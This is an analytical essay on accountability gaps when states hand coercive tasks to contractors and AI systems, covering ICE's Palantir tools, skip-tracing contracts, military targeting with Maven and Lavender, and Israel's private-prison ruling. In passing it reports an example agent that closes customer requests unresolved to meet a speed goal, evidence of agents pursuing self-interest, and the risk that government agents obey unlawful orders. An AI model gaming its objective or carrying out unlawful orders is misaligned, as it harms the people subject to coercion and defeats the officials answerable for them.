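# Accountability for State Coercion Carried Out by Contractors and by AI Agents

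## What it means to hold a delegated power to account

A coercive function is a state task that uses or directly sets up force, detention, surveillance or the taking of property. Examples include locking a cell door and deciding who stays in jail until trial. States pass many of these tasks to others. A contractor is a private company that a state pays to perform a task, such as running a prison, or a member of that company's staff. A vendor is a company that supplies an AI system to a state. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) describes a privately owned program that US courts widely use to predict reoffending when they set bail and sentences. The company that sells it is a vendor, and the program is a decision aid, meaning software whose output a human ought to weigh before acting.

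Given a goal, an AI agent makes a plan, uses other software and takes actions with little human involvement, whereas a decision aid only advises. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses these abilities to distinguish agents from models that only produce content. An agent with the goal of bringing in people who have missed court dates might search address records, choose whom to pursue and send a patrol after them. Fixed-rule programs, such as a speed-camera system that issues a fine whenever a reading passes a set limit, are much older than decision aids or agents. Much of the evidence on automated coercion concerns fixed-rule programs and decision aids, and it may not hold for agents.

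Delegating state coercion can leave an accountability gap, meaning a harm for which, in practice, no person or body has to answer. A remedy is any arrangement that prevents, exposes, punishes or compensates for abuse of a delegated power. To judge whether a remedy works, we need a fairly strict idea of what it means to answer for something.

### Four conditions

Accountability is a loose term in politics. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow definition that scholars of public administration now often use. He defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a minister, a court, an audit office or even a journalist.

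The definition excludes transparency and control, which can pass for accountability. A ministry that posts its detention figures online is transparent, but publication alone doesn't put it before a forum that can question it. A ministry that gives its contractors orders controls them, but orders direct future conduct, while accountability concerns past conduct. Bovens argued that accountability also requires the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is only volunteering information, though some scholars thought reporting and debate were enough. The consequences can be informal and can come from someone other than the forum. An ombudsman with no power to fine anyone can still secure redress, because parliament can press the minister and the minister can press the agency.

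Accountability therefore has four conditions: somebody with a duty to answer, a record of the conduct for the forum to ask about, a body with the power to judge, and the possibility of a consequence that matters to the one judged. The last condition goes slightly beyond Bovens, who asked only that consequences might follow. The difference rarely matters when people are judged. When the former European commissioner Edith Cresson went before a Belgian criminal court over allegations of nepotism, the bad publicity was itself a consequence, as Bovens points out. An operator can retrain a program or switch it off, but there is little reason to think that either acts as a penalty for the program.

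The duty is often the hardest condition to establish, because large organisations spread decisions over many people. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can hold to account the whole organisation, its head, every member equally, or each individual in proportion to what they did. Bovens considers individual accountability the most defensible morally, though it demands the most evidence. Contracting involves more people in these decisions, and software adds those who chose the training data, wrote the purchase order and set the threshold for an alert.

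Software itself cannot be held to account, at least under present law. Busuioc, who applies Bovens's scheme to decision aids in government, holds that the actors remain human and that responsibility lies with the companies that provide a system and the public bodies that buy and use it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about the legal system at large, which regulates even states and corporations through the humans who act for them. A New York appeals court observed in 2014 that chimpanzees, unlike people, cannot bear legal duties. The paper proposes to change the present arrangement by placing legal duties directly on AI agents.

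### Why states delegate

Economists analyse delegation as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal gives a task to an agent whose interests and information differ from the principal's. "Agent" here means anyone who acts for another, including a prison company that uses no AI. The classic treatment is Jensen and Meckling (1976), and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out its three kinds of agency cost. When a state hires a prison company, the state spends money on inspectors (monitoring), the company spends money on assurances of its good conduct (bonding), and the company's conduct still differs somewhat from what the state wanted (residual loss). Delegation is worthwhile when its gains exceed the sum of these costs.

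The usual case for outsourcing rests on the common belief, quoted by Michaels in *Privatization's Pretensions* (2010), that private firms work "better, faster, and cheaper" than government. On this view, competition punishes waste, and a firm can hire, promote and dismiss more freely than a civil service. Mendelson (2017), in *Supervising Outsourcing*, adds that private bodies bring technical expertise and staff that an agency may lack. These arguments rest on incentives, not measured savings. Michaels notes that the gains shrink where few firms compete for the contract. Mendelson finds private performance easiest to defend when officials can specify the task in advance and supervise it easily, as with meals for troops. Guarding prisoners is different because a guard uses discretion all day, mostly out of public view, over people who cannot choose another provider.

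The objections to outsourcing include abuse of discretion, cost overruns, secrecy and conflicts of interest. Mendelson repeats the legal scholar Sharon Dolovich's concern that a private prison's financial interests may influence the testimony its staff give at an inmate's parole hearing. The standard answer is to have a public official supervise the contractor. Mendelson doubts that an official's presence is enough, because the official may lack expertise and information and may feel pressure to be lenient with the firm. Her essay is mainly about arrangements looser than ordinary contracts, though she sees important parallels between the two.

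Principal-agent theory also has a serious weakness when applied to coercion, because it counts only losses to the principal. A detainee is neither principal nor agent, and the state may lose nothing when a detainee is ill-treated unless a court or parliament imposes a penalty.

Michaels takes the objection beyond most critics' worry that contractors will stray from what the government wants. He argues that governments also outsource in ways that let them do what the law would otherwise forbid or hinder, and he calls such contracts "workarounds". In one of his scenarios, the US Department of Homeland Security wants to search personal data about suspects, but federal privacy laws limit what its officials may collect without a court's authorisation. Those laws largely do not apply to private data brokers, so the department hires brokers to gather the data and pass it on. Other workarounds constrain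 the next administration, bypass civil servants who object, or hide a policy's consequences from voters, as when contractors serve in an unpopular war and their deaths are left out of the official count.

The contractor in these cases may be law-abiding. Michaels argues that contractors become "too accountable" to the executive that hired them, while the executive is itself an unfaithful agent of the legislature, the courts and the voters. He shows an opportunity and a motive for workarounds, but concedes that nobody has measured how common they are. He does not require intent, since a workaround can arise by accident. His argument still bears on the choice of remedy, because closer supervision by the executive will not help a person whom the executive meant to place beyond the law's protection.

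### When the delegate is software

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) applies principal-agent theory to AI and identifies three tensions. Assessability is limited because it is hard to understand how an opaque system reached a decision. Dependency develops when an agency loses its own expertise and can no longer take the work back. Contestability suffers when people have no clear way to challenge a decision. Of the four conditions for accountability, low assessability undermines the record and low contestability removes the judge. Dependency weakens the consequence, because an agency that cannot manage without a system will struggle to threaten its vendor with cancellation. The paper predicts a pattern of "failure by success", in which early efficiency gains encourage wider use, which then leads to a loss of control.

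They tested how the British public would react to such a prospect in a survey experiment. Each of 1,198 people read three short descriptions of government work, on tax, welfare benefits and bail. Some versions described humans doing the work, some described AI doing it with clear advantages, and some added to the AI description a paragraph on one of the three tensions. Describing only the advantages raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but also raised the sense of losing control by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. When the text mentioned a tension, trust fell below the level for human officials, and the sense of lost control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4. Between 66 and 71 percent of those readers wanted the state to use less AI. The results held for bail, the only coercive function of the three. The experiment measured attitudes towards hypothetical systems, so it cannot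 show how much control officials really lose.

Principal-agent theory fits AI worst in its central assumption, that the agent is self-interested and may shirk. The principal responds with pay and penalties, but these don't work on software, which has no wages or career to protect. Wuttke and colleagues adapt the model by replacing motive with technical error: biased data or a poorly defined objective can make a system's output differ from what the principal wanted. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that is told to resolve customer requests quickly and closes them unresolved.

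Kolt gives two reasons why incentives work poorly on AI agents. First, software maximises whatever its developers set it to maximise, which need not be money, and giving it a financial interest of its own would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to prevent. Second, many of its failures are failures of competence, as when a customer-service agent meets an unfamiliar case and gives out wrong information. Kolt does cite limited but growing evidence that AI agents pursue something like self-interest, but even that would not give a court anything familiar to take away. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2022) quotes the legal scholars Lemley and Casey, who argue that sanctions deter robots only so far as the robots' algorithms take sanctions into account. In practice, then, a penalty has to fall on a person or company that can change the software.

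The other difference is obedience. A human guard may refuse an illegal order, out of conscience or fear of prosecution. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that government AI agents may be much more willing to carry out unlawful orders unless developers design them to follow the law. Such agents would suit an executive looking for one of Michaels's workarounds. O'Keefe and colleagues also see an opportunity, because developers can try to build refusal of illegal orders into an agent before deployment. They think this is especially useful in government work, where immunities often shield officials and the state from liability afterwards.

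### One wrongful detention, two versions

Suppose a man spends three nights in a cell because someone mistook him for another man with a similar name and face. In the first version, a guard at a private detention centre skips an identity check. The guard has duties under the law and the company's rules, and the company has duties under its contract. An intake log shows who signed, colleagues can testify, and a lawyer can question the guard. A court or an inspectorate can pass judgement, and the guard may then lose their job and the company may lose money. All four conditions can be met, but whether they are met in a real case depends on an accurate log, a court with jurisdiction and a law that lets the claim proceed.

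In the second version, a face-matching program flags the man and a police officer detains him because of the match. The program is a decision aid, so an officer still makes the arrest, but the duty is now split among the officer, the agency that set the matching threshold and the vendor that trained the system. Each can blame the others. The record shows when the program produced the match but may not show why, and the vendor may refuse to explain further by claiming a trade secret.

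Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that nobody should accept such claims at face value, because developers and deployers are also agents of the public and secrecy can hide choices that served their own interests. Cofone and Strandburg would start with error rates, which an agency can disclose without revealing trade secrets or helping anyone game the system. If these rates differed sharply between social groups, there would be a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the decision-maker would have to rebut. Such a disparity is realistic here, since Busuioc reports much higher error rates for minorities in facial recognition.

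A court can still judge whether the officer was right to rely on the flag, but the choices that produced the flag are harder to review. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, calls it an "oversight fallacy" to attach accountability to visible outcomes when designers and managers settled the important trade-offs earlier. His main illustration is an invented city platform, so this is an argument and not an empirical finding, but the arrested man would face the same difficulty. An officer who followed procedure may deserve no consequences, and the vendor loses revenue only if the agency is able and willing to cancel the contract. If an AI agent selects the man and dispatches the patrol itself, no officer assesses the match, and the same mistake can recur in many cases before a human reviews one.

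Comparing contractors with AI agents shows four possible outcomes for any remedy. It may have worked for contractors and also work for AI agents, because the conditions it depends on hold for both. For example, the threat of losing a contract might affect a software vendor as much as a guard company. It may have worked for contractors but not work for AI agents, which is the danger for prosecutions that depend on finding one culpable individual. It may have already failed for contractors, leaving their victims without redress. Or it may work better for AI agents, because an agency can require a program to log each step and can test it on thousands of old cases before using it on a new one, which it can't do with a guard.

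## Which coercive tasks states now give to AI systems

Whether a remedy that worked for contractors will also work for an AI system depends partly on how much of the task the system does. Cases can be compared on a four-step scale. A system *informs* when it gives facts to an official, and *recommends* when it proposes a person or a course of action. It *decides* when its output settles the matter unless somebody steps in, and *acts* when it also carries out the decision. A speed camera informs if it only measures a car's speed, recommends if it flags the car for an officer to check, decides if its reading alone makes the driver liable, and acts if it also issues the fine.

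A system's place on the scale depends on how people use it as well as on its design. A list of names is a recommendation if an officer investigates each one, but it is close to a decision if the officer approves the names without checking them.

Governments publish little about how their officers use these systems, and the evidence varies in quality. Procurement records show that an agency paid a company and roughly what it paid for. Official inventories give the agency's own description of a system. Companies' websites are advertising. Journalists often have to infer how a system is used from all three.

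### From data to a name

US immigration enforcement uses a chain of such systems that is unusually well documented. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), an agency of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), finds, detains and deports people who are in the country without permission. Its officers need data, then a name, then an address, and finally a way to confirm the identity of the person they find there. Private companies now sell ICE software or services for each stage.

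Palantir, a US data-analysis company, supplies much of the software that combines the data. DHS bought a case-management database from it in 2014 for about $42 million, according to the law professor Chinmayi Sharma in *The Dangers of Privatized, Automated Immigration Enforcement* (McBrien, Sharma and Patja, 2026). In April 2025 ICE gave Palantir another $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, which Sharma describes as a new layer on that database that can also take in other vendors' data. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which catalogues changes in US policy, cites three functions from ICE's written justification for the contract: identifying and apprehending people whom ICE has prioritised for removal, tracking people who leave voluntarily, and making deportation logistics more efficient. Palantir was due to deliver a prototype by September 2025.

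These documents show what ICE ordered, but not how much the finished product does without an officer. *Why Palantir's ImmigrationOS Endangers Democracy and the Rule of Law* (Hendrix, 2026), an interview with Sharma and her co-author, calls ImmigrationOS a platform for "end-to-end automated enforcement". But software that only informs and recommends could perform all three listed functions.

ELITE, another Palantir product, helps officers turn data into leads. ICE has used it since June 2025, and DHS's public inventory of AI systems lists it as *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*. According to DHS, ELITE uses language models only to extract addresses from criminal records such as rap sheets and warrants, where the text is often hard to read. Officers then review the resulting leads and share the usable ones across offices, so by DHS's account the AI only provides information.

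Sharma describes a much broader system. She says ELITE combines many sources, including public tips to ICE hotlines, and identifies areas where many people of interest to ICE are likely to be. For each person, it can produce a dossier with a photograph, phone number, workplace, household members and social media posts. Both descriptions may be accurate, because DHS's entry covers the part of ELITE that uses AI, and ordinary database software can draw a map or assemble a file. The distinction matters little to someone named in a dossier, and ELITE as a whole seems to recommend where officers should go and whom they should look for.

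The tips may be mistaken or malicious. The evidence that ELITE uses them comes from Sharma's account, as DHS does not mention them in its ELITE entry. If software ranks tips by urgency, it recommends whom ICE should investigate first. The ranking may also determine which tips nobody reads, since a busy office may not reach the bottom of the list.

### From a name to an address

ICE has no reliable address for many people on its lists, and it pays contractors to find one. This work is called skip tracing, a debt-collection term for locating a person through records, online searches and physical surveillance. ICE first proposed the programme in October 2025, with batches of 10,000 names per company, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE proposes private "bounty hunters" to locate, track, and serve documents*. Within a month, ICE had expanded the terms to as many as 50,000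 names a month and up to $281.25 million per company. Contractors work from case files that ICE exports for them and have no direct access to its databases.

In late 2025, DHS awarded 13 companies contracts potentially worth $1.2 billion, according to a Scripps News investigation cited in The Marshall Project's *DHS Paying Local Police Millions in Quieter Approach to Immigration Enforcement*. Actual orders have been far smaller. In August 2026, ICE placed new orders worth $57.1 million with 14 companies, or about $4 million each, though each order was roughly triple the company's first.

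The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ICE agents aren't solely on the streets* summarises an analysis of the programme by the American Immigration Council, a nonprofit. ICE sends the companies names, dates of birth and last known addresses. The companies verify the addresses and take time-stamped photographs of homes and workplaces so that ICE can make arrests. According to the council, the effort targets more than one million people.

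Companies earn a fixed price per case, with a bonus if they confirm a location within one or two weeks. The Washington Post reported, and The Marshall Project repeats, that ICE officials told contractors they wanted cases finished "as quickly as possible". ICE's original proposal also included payments for good quality and for compliance with legal and ethical standards, and the later terms mention accuracy. But an accuracy bonus offsets the incentive to rush only if somebody finds the mistakes. The council noted that the public does not know which databases the companies use or how anyone vets the information and corrects errors.

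The council also found that contractors increasingly use AI to handle more cases over larger areas. ICE lets these contractors choose their own software. In a November 2025 contracting document, it told companies to bring their own skip-tracing tools, according to The Intercept's *ICE Hires Immigrant Bounty Hunters From Private Prison Company GEO Group*. One of those companies is BI Incorporated, whose parent company, GEO Group, runs private immigration detention centres. ICE had already paid BI $1.6 million when The Intercept reported the deal, and the contract could grow to $121 million by 2027. The contract record doesn't specify whether BI will use investigators on the ground, software or both. BI has also spent years fitting immigrants with GPS ankle monitors, and The Intercept points out that its location data would be valuable for this work. It is reasonable to infer that BI could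 use the data this way, but no document shows that it does.

GEO Group can now earn money from both finding people and detaining them. Another skip-tracing company, ResponseAI, won a contract in October 2026 worth up to $2.06 billion to run the government's "self-deportation" programme (Chapin, Wriston and m., 2026, *DHS Taps ResponseAI, an ICE Skip-Tracing Contractor, to Run Self-Deportation Contract*). It will contact people who sign up to leave, book their flights, pay their stipends and track their cases until they have gone. The company's name is not evidence of how much of this work it will automate.

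The closest thing to an AI agent in this chain comes from AI Solutions 87. 404 Media's *ICE Contracts Company Making Bounty Hunter AI Agents* found procurement records showing that ICE had paid the company hundreds of thousands of dollars for services to the branch that arrests and deports people. The company claims that its "AI agents" rapidly find people of interest and map out their family and other associates. Software that pursued such a goal through a series of searches would fit the definition of an agent, but only the payment is on record, and the product description comes from the company. Even as described, the software would stop at telling officers where someone is. It might still enlarge the task by bringing in associates whom ICE had not asked about.

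### At the door

Mobile Fortify is a face-recognition app that ICE officers use to check a person's identity and immigration status during an encounter. Formally, it only provides information. Sharma told McBrien of reported cases in which people showed officers a birth certificate and the officers believed the app instead. She also says that ICE trains and directs its officers to treat such products as authoritative. If so, officers are letting the app decide a person's identity and immigration status, and only acting on the result. Her evidence is second-hand, and it suggests that officers have trusted the app over documents but not how often. Sharma adds that very little is known about how inaccurate these systems are, which makes an officer's trust in them hard to justify.

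In October 2026, ICE also asked companies for information about an AI product that would build voice profiles from detainees' recorded phone calls, including profiles of the people outside detention who answered. *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees* (Manríquez, 2026) reports that when a company asked how long ICE would keep the profiles, the agency replied that it had not specified a period. A request for information comes before any contract, so this system is only a proposal.

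### Vendors as a governing power

Sharma and Sam Adler, a law student at Fordham, argue in a draft article, "Immigration Enforcement Intermediaries," that technology vendors have become a third power in immigration enforcement, alongside the federal government and the states. They start from the constitutional rule that the federal government cannot force states to help it enforce immigration law. Because it long depended on their information and staff anyway, states and cities could bargain or refuse. New York City, for example, declines to give ICE information about immigrants who live there.

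Vendors weaken that bargaining position, as Sharma and Adler explained to Hendrix. A data broker can sell ICE the data that a city will not hand over, and automation reduces the need for local officers. A policy change may then require only a new contract or a software update, without a vote in Congress or public comment. Fewer civil servants also handle the change who might object to it, alert an inspector or leak it to the press. This resembles what Michaels called a workaround, except that the obstacle here is a reluctant city as well as a privacy law.

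Sharma and Adler describe Palantir as the hub of the system and other vendors as the spokes. Because these other vendors use compatible data formats, ICE can replace any that leave. By Sharma's own account, then, most vendors could not stop the system by leaving it, so they do not govern in any ordinary sense. Palantir may be the exception, because DHS has justified contracts without competition by saying that no other company could do the job. The evidence that vendors strengthen the federal executive against the states is clearer than the evidence that they rule in their own right.

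McBrien put to Sharma the obvious objection that governments regularly outsource important work, often to good effect, and that voters chose an administration that had promised more deportations than its own staff could carry out. Sharma answered that even a president with wide powers should meet some friction, such as public information, public participation and human judgement, because such friction helps make the use of power legitimate.

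The government says that officers still decide. In the ELITE entry, DHS states that officers validate the output and that enforcement decisions rest on a full investigation, so it concluded that ELITE was not "high-impact" AI. This is plausible for address extraction, since an officer can compare the address with the warrant it came from. It is less convincing for the whole chain, because a lead from ELITE and a contractor's photograph of the house may both go back to the same outdated record. The entry gives no figure for how often officers reject a lead, which would help to test the government's claim.

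### Choosing targets in war

Armed forces use AI to help plan lethal attacks. In the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American forces reportedly used Palantir's Maven Smart System, together with Anthropic's language model Claude, to identify priority targets and help select munitions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war* reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign's regional command, confirmed the use of AI tools to sift data. He also said that humans always make the final decision on targets, which would mean that Maven only recommends them. Claude may no longer be involved, because the Pentagon planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified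 AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

Human Rights Watch doubts that a final human decision is enough. The law of war requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and AI can produce targets faster than people can check them. The organisation argues that an army that chooses a faster method cannot then use lack of time as an excuse for not checking targets properly.

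On the first day of the campaign, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, reportedly killing at least 175 people, about 120 of them children. Common Dreams reported that members of Congress asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a human had verified it. The answers are still not public. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's role unclear, although the same passage refers to an AI-generated target list. It also cites a preliminary military assessment that US intelligence maps had failed to show the building's conversion from military to civilian use. If that assessment is correct, the original error was in the data. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says that AI can amplify an intelligence failure it did not cause.

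Investigators reportedly submitted the Pentagon's inquiry in April, but the Pentagon had still not released it in July, according to the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand (2026). A Pentagon official said that month the investigation was continuing, The Jerusalem Post reported. In September, experts working for the UN's human rights body found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in two strikes, including the one on the school, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). As of early December 2026, no official inquiry is known to have published findings on an AI system's role in civilian deaths.

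In *Maven's dawn*, the journalist Shabibi (2026) describes a 2019 US raid in Syria during which Maven's image-recognition software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. A ground commander called in an attack that killed two farm workers and severed the right arm of a third, Barakat. The US military rejected Barakat's claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. The software only provided information, but without it the commander might not have known the vehicle was there. Shabibi also found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, though its effect is hard to show because the number of strikes in which it played a part remains classified.

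Israel has used a system called Lavender to help select targets in Gaza. +972 Magazine, whose reporting Human Rights Watch relies on, found that Lavender nominated tens of thousands of people as suspected members of armed groups. Intelligence officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each nomination, often confirming only that the target was male, although they knew that some of the identifications were wrong. Lavender's nominations were formally recommendations, but the review was so brief that the system came close to making the decision itself. Britain has tested a prototype targeting system called ASGARD in a NATO exercise in Estonia. ASGARD is meant to cut the time needed to strike a target from hours or days to minutes, and it reportedly keeps a human involved.

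### How much of this is delegation to agents

Some weapons reach the last step of the scale. Human Rights Watch lists several that use AI in critical functions, including Ukraine's Saker Scout drone and the Kargu-2, which forces in Libya reportedly used. These weapons can select and attack a target without human intervention, though their task is much narrower than that of an agent that plans an investigation. In immigration enforcement, no public document shows software ordering or making an arrest.

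| System | Step on the scale | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ImmigrationOS | Informs or recommends | Contract document |
| ELITE | AI informs; the whole product appears to recommend | Official inventory; Sharma's account |
| AI Solutions 87's "agents" | Informs or recommends | Payment records; company's claims |
| Mobile Fortify | Informs; reportedly decides in some encounters | Second-hand reports |
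| Maven Smart System | Recommends | Officials' statements; press reports |
| Lavender | Recommends; close to deciding in practice | Press interviews with officers |
| Saker Scout, Kargu-2 | Reportedly acts | Press and UN reports |

The public record therefore shows few cases of states delegating coercive tasks to agents in the strict sense. Most of these systems are decision aids, and the more common problem is that a user has too little time, information or freedom to disagree with the system's output.

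Coercive tasks often involve both a company and an AI system. Palantir supplies ImmigrationOS, ELITE and the Maven Smart System, which officials use themselves. In skip tracing, however, a contractor does the work and may use another vendor's AI. ICE had orders with 14 skip-tracing companies in August 2026, and the public record does not show how many of them use AI or for which steps. Someone whom ICE arrests because of a wrong address may have to trace the mistake through the agency, the contractor and the contractor's supplier, without knowing at the start that software was involved.

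## Rules that reserve some functions for public officials

One remedy is a law that names certain functions and forbids the state to hand them to anyone else, which stops chains of agencies, contractors and software suppliers from forming. Such a ban applies even without a victim or proof of fault, but it requires a clear list of functions and someone willing to enforce it against the government's wishes. The Montreux Document, a non-binding 2008 text on private military and security companies, advises states to decide which services they will not outsource.

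### The American list

Under US rules, work that only government officials may perform is called an "inherently governmental function". The main rule is in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs federal purchasing. The codified text of that rule, *7.503 Policy* (2026), forbids agencies to contract out these functions and gives 20 examples. A few involve coercion, such as directly conducting criminal investigations, controlling prosecutions and commanding military forces. Most are routine government work, such as setting budget policy, awarding contracts or interviewing candidates for federal jobs.

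Guarding prisoners appears instead on a second list, of work that is generally not inherently governmental, which includes security work "such as prisoner detention or transport". A company may therefore guard the people in a detention centre, but it may not draft an official's testimony to Congress about the centre. The first list is open-ended, so an agency could decide to reserve the use of force against detainees for officials, but the examples give it no reason to. The ban on outsourcing criminal investigations does not clearly cover a company that traces people for ICE to deport, even if its staff do the same work as detectives, because deportation is a civil matter in US law.

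The second list also lets contractors support decisions that they may not make. A contractor may not determine agency policy, but it may supply the analysis and strategy options from which officials choose. It may also vote on the board that evaluates bids, though not on the board that selects the winner. Under the rule, support work can come close to being inherently governmental because of how the contractor does it or how officials manage it. The test is how far the contractor's work restricts the discretion, responsibility or accountability of the officials who use it. An arrangement that leaves an official no practical choice but to accept the contractor's conclusion would fail that test.

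Agencies, however, apply the test to their own contracts. Before a purchase, the agency head or the official who defines what the agency needs must certify in writing that none of the work is inherently governmental. The White House's Office of Management and Budget may review and change the agency's decision. The rule gives detainees no role in either step. Michaels worried about executives that outsource to escape legal limits, and here the executive also decides whether the limit applies.

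A rewrite of the whole regulation, which began under a 2025 executive order, has barely changed these rules. *Decoding the FAR Overhaul*, a guide from the law firm Wiley, explains that agencies first adopt model text through "class deviations", which are agency-wide departures from the codified rules. Formal rule-making comes later, and the codified version of March 2026 still had the old wording. The FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text for Parts 7, 24, and 44* (2025) announced the new text for this part, which keeps the ban, the 20 examples and the written certification. One example is now narrower. Determining agency policy used to include deciding the "content and application" of regulations, but *FAR Overhaul* mentions only their application. Prisoner detention is still on the permitted list, now under "contract management support".

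### Israel's ruling against a private prison

Israel's Supreme Court went much further than the American rule. In 2004 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed a law allowing one privately run prison for up to 800 inmates near Beersheba. The state expected the company to save it 290 to 350 million shekels over about 25 years and to improve conditions in an overcrowded system. A law school's human rights division and a retired senior prison officer challenged the law. In *Academic Center of Law and Business v. Minister of Finance* (HCJ 2605/05, 2009), eight of nine justices struck the law down before the prison had taken any inmates.

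The law included safeguards. State inspectors would have worked inside the prison, and inmates could have petitioned the courts as in any other prison. The state would have paid for available places, so the company would have had no direct reason to keep cells full. Only the public prison service could have held disciplinary hearings. But the company's staff could have isolated an inmate for up to 48 hours, used force to conduct searches, inspected inmates' naked bodies and fired on people trying to escape.

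The petitioners argued that a company would treat inmates worse than the state did. President Dorit Beinisch, who wrote the main opinion, thought the concern reasonable but did not base her decision on it, because the harm had not yet occurred and the evidence from other countries was mixed. She held instead that the transfer of power was itself the violation, even if conditions in both kinds of prison were identical.

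Her first ground was liberty. She reasoned that imprisonment is legitimate only when it serves an essential public interest, so it matters whether the body running the prison acts mainly for the public or mainly for profit. In her view, a sentence carried out by a company loses part of its legitimacy, and the inmate suffers a further loss of liberty beyond the imprisonment itself. Her second ground was dignity. She held that a private prison makes the inmate a means to profit, and that handing the power to imprison to a company also expresses disrespect, given how Israeli society understands imprisonment. She considered this an objective harm that does not depend on whether any inmate feels insulted.

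Rights in Israel are not absolute, so the court asked whether the violation was proportionate. It assumed that the private prison would save money, and it could not conclude that a milder scheme would work as well. One such scheme was the French model, in which companies provide services such as food and laundry while the state remains responsible for security. The law failed the last part of the proportionality test, which weighs the benefit against the harm to rights. Better supervision would have reduced the risk of abuse, but it would not have changed the result, because the court objected to the transfer of power to a private company.

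Justice Edmond Levy dissented. He thought the state had exchanged its powers for supervisory ones without giving them up, and could take the prison back at any time. Nobody yet knew whether the prison would violate rights disproportionately, so he would have let it open and judged it on the results. He also thought privatisation was a matter for public debate and the Knesset.

The ruling has had few followers abroad, and its reasoning suggests why. Beinisch based it on Israel's Basic Law and the values of Israeli society, which gives foreign courts little reason to adopt it. She acknowledged that no other court had found private prisons unconstitutional. American judges saw no constitutional problem with them, and one federal appeals judge, Richard Posner, wrote that inmates who raised such an argument "would be foolish to do so". An expert for the state advised that a challenge would probably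 fail in Britain too, partly because the European Convention on Human Rights gave no clear basis for one. The United States and Britain also had a history of private prisons. Beinisch was inclined to also recognise a "hard core" of powers that the government must always exercise itself, including imprisonment and organised force, but she left that question open.

### Why it might matter who acts

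Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel defend this position on philosophical grounds in *The Case Against Privatization* (2013). They argue that some acts, above all punishment, serve their purpose only when public officials perform them. If a private citizen locked a convicted thief in a cellar for the term a court had ordered, the thief would lose as much freedom as in prison, but the state would not have punished him. Most other arguments about privatisation concern whether companies do the work better or worse than governments.

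Dorfman and Harel argue that an official must show deference, which means acting from the state's point of view and setting aside a personal view of what the public interest requires. A uniform or a government salary is not enough to make someone an official. They think deference is possible only within a shared practice in which politicians can guide and correct officials as the work goes on. A contractor accepts a set of terms and otherwise relies on its own judgement. It may serve the public well, but in their view its actions remain private acts that the state has paid for.

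The line between public officials and contractors is less sharp than this suggests. A public guard may work only for the wages, and a contract can require a company to take daily instructions from a ministry. If the test is openness to political guidance, a closely supervised contractor might meet it better than an independent public agency.

The more common objection is that outcomes matter more than who acts. An inmate could reasonably prefer a safe private prison to a dangerous public one, and Israel's public prisons were badly overcrowded. Medina adds, in *The Israeli Supreme Court Decision to Invalidate Prison Privatization*, that part of the court's reasoning did concern outcomes, since it treated the culture of profit-making organisations as a source of abuse, yet that its analysis was "profoundly non-empirical". This criticism is fair when applied to the court's claims about inherent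 risks from the profit motive, but it does not apply to the claim that the transfer is wrong in itself, because no data about prison conditions could confirm or refute that claim.

Dorfman and Harel can reply that they have identified a real drawback of privatisation without claiming that it outweighs every benefit. This makes their theory easier to accept but a weaker basis for a ban, because someone must still weigh that drawback against benefits such as less crowded cells.

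### Whether software can act for the public

Harel and Gadi Perl extended the theory in *Can AI-Based Decisions Be Genuinely Public?* (2024). They argue that a decision by an AI algorithm cannot count as a public decision, meaning one made in the name of the citizens, and that governments should consider this before replacing officials with AI. On this view, a parole algorithm's ruling would not be a decision by the state even if the algorithm were more accurate than any parole board.

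Speed cameras are a hard case for their argument. Legislators set the limit and the fine, and a fixed-rule program applies both without discretion, so it seems natural to call the fine an act of the state. The argument is more persuasive for a system that learns its own criteria from data, because nobody in government chose those criteria. If the system is only a decision aid, an official can still make the decision an act of the state by judging the case afresh, though officials may not do so in practice.

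Dorfman and Harel's theory is harder to apply to AI agents than to prison companies. In the theory, a prison company lacks the required deference because it has its own viewpoint and stands outside the chain of political guidance. An AI agent is closer to a deferential civil servant in that officials can quickly rewrite its instructions and it needs no financial stake in the result. However, a private vendor trained it, and that training shapes what it does in cases its instructions do not cover. It also cannot answer to citizens for what it did. If deference only means following public guidance, a well-designed agent could qualify. Harel and Perl's conclusion depends on the more demanding idea that an official takes part in a practice with other people and shares responsibility for it.

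The Israeli ruling gives them only partial support. Its arguments about liberty and dignity both depend on the profit motive, which is absent when a public prison service runs an agent itself. The agent's vendor profits from the sale, but so does any company that sells locks to a prison. The argument about social meaning could still apply, because a society might come to see confinement by a machine as an expression of contempt. The unease that Wuttke and colleagues found in Britain falls some way short of a shared belief that automated decisions degrade people.

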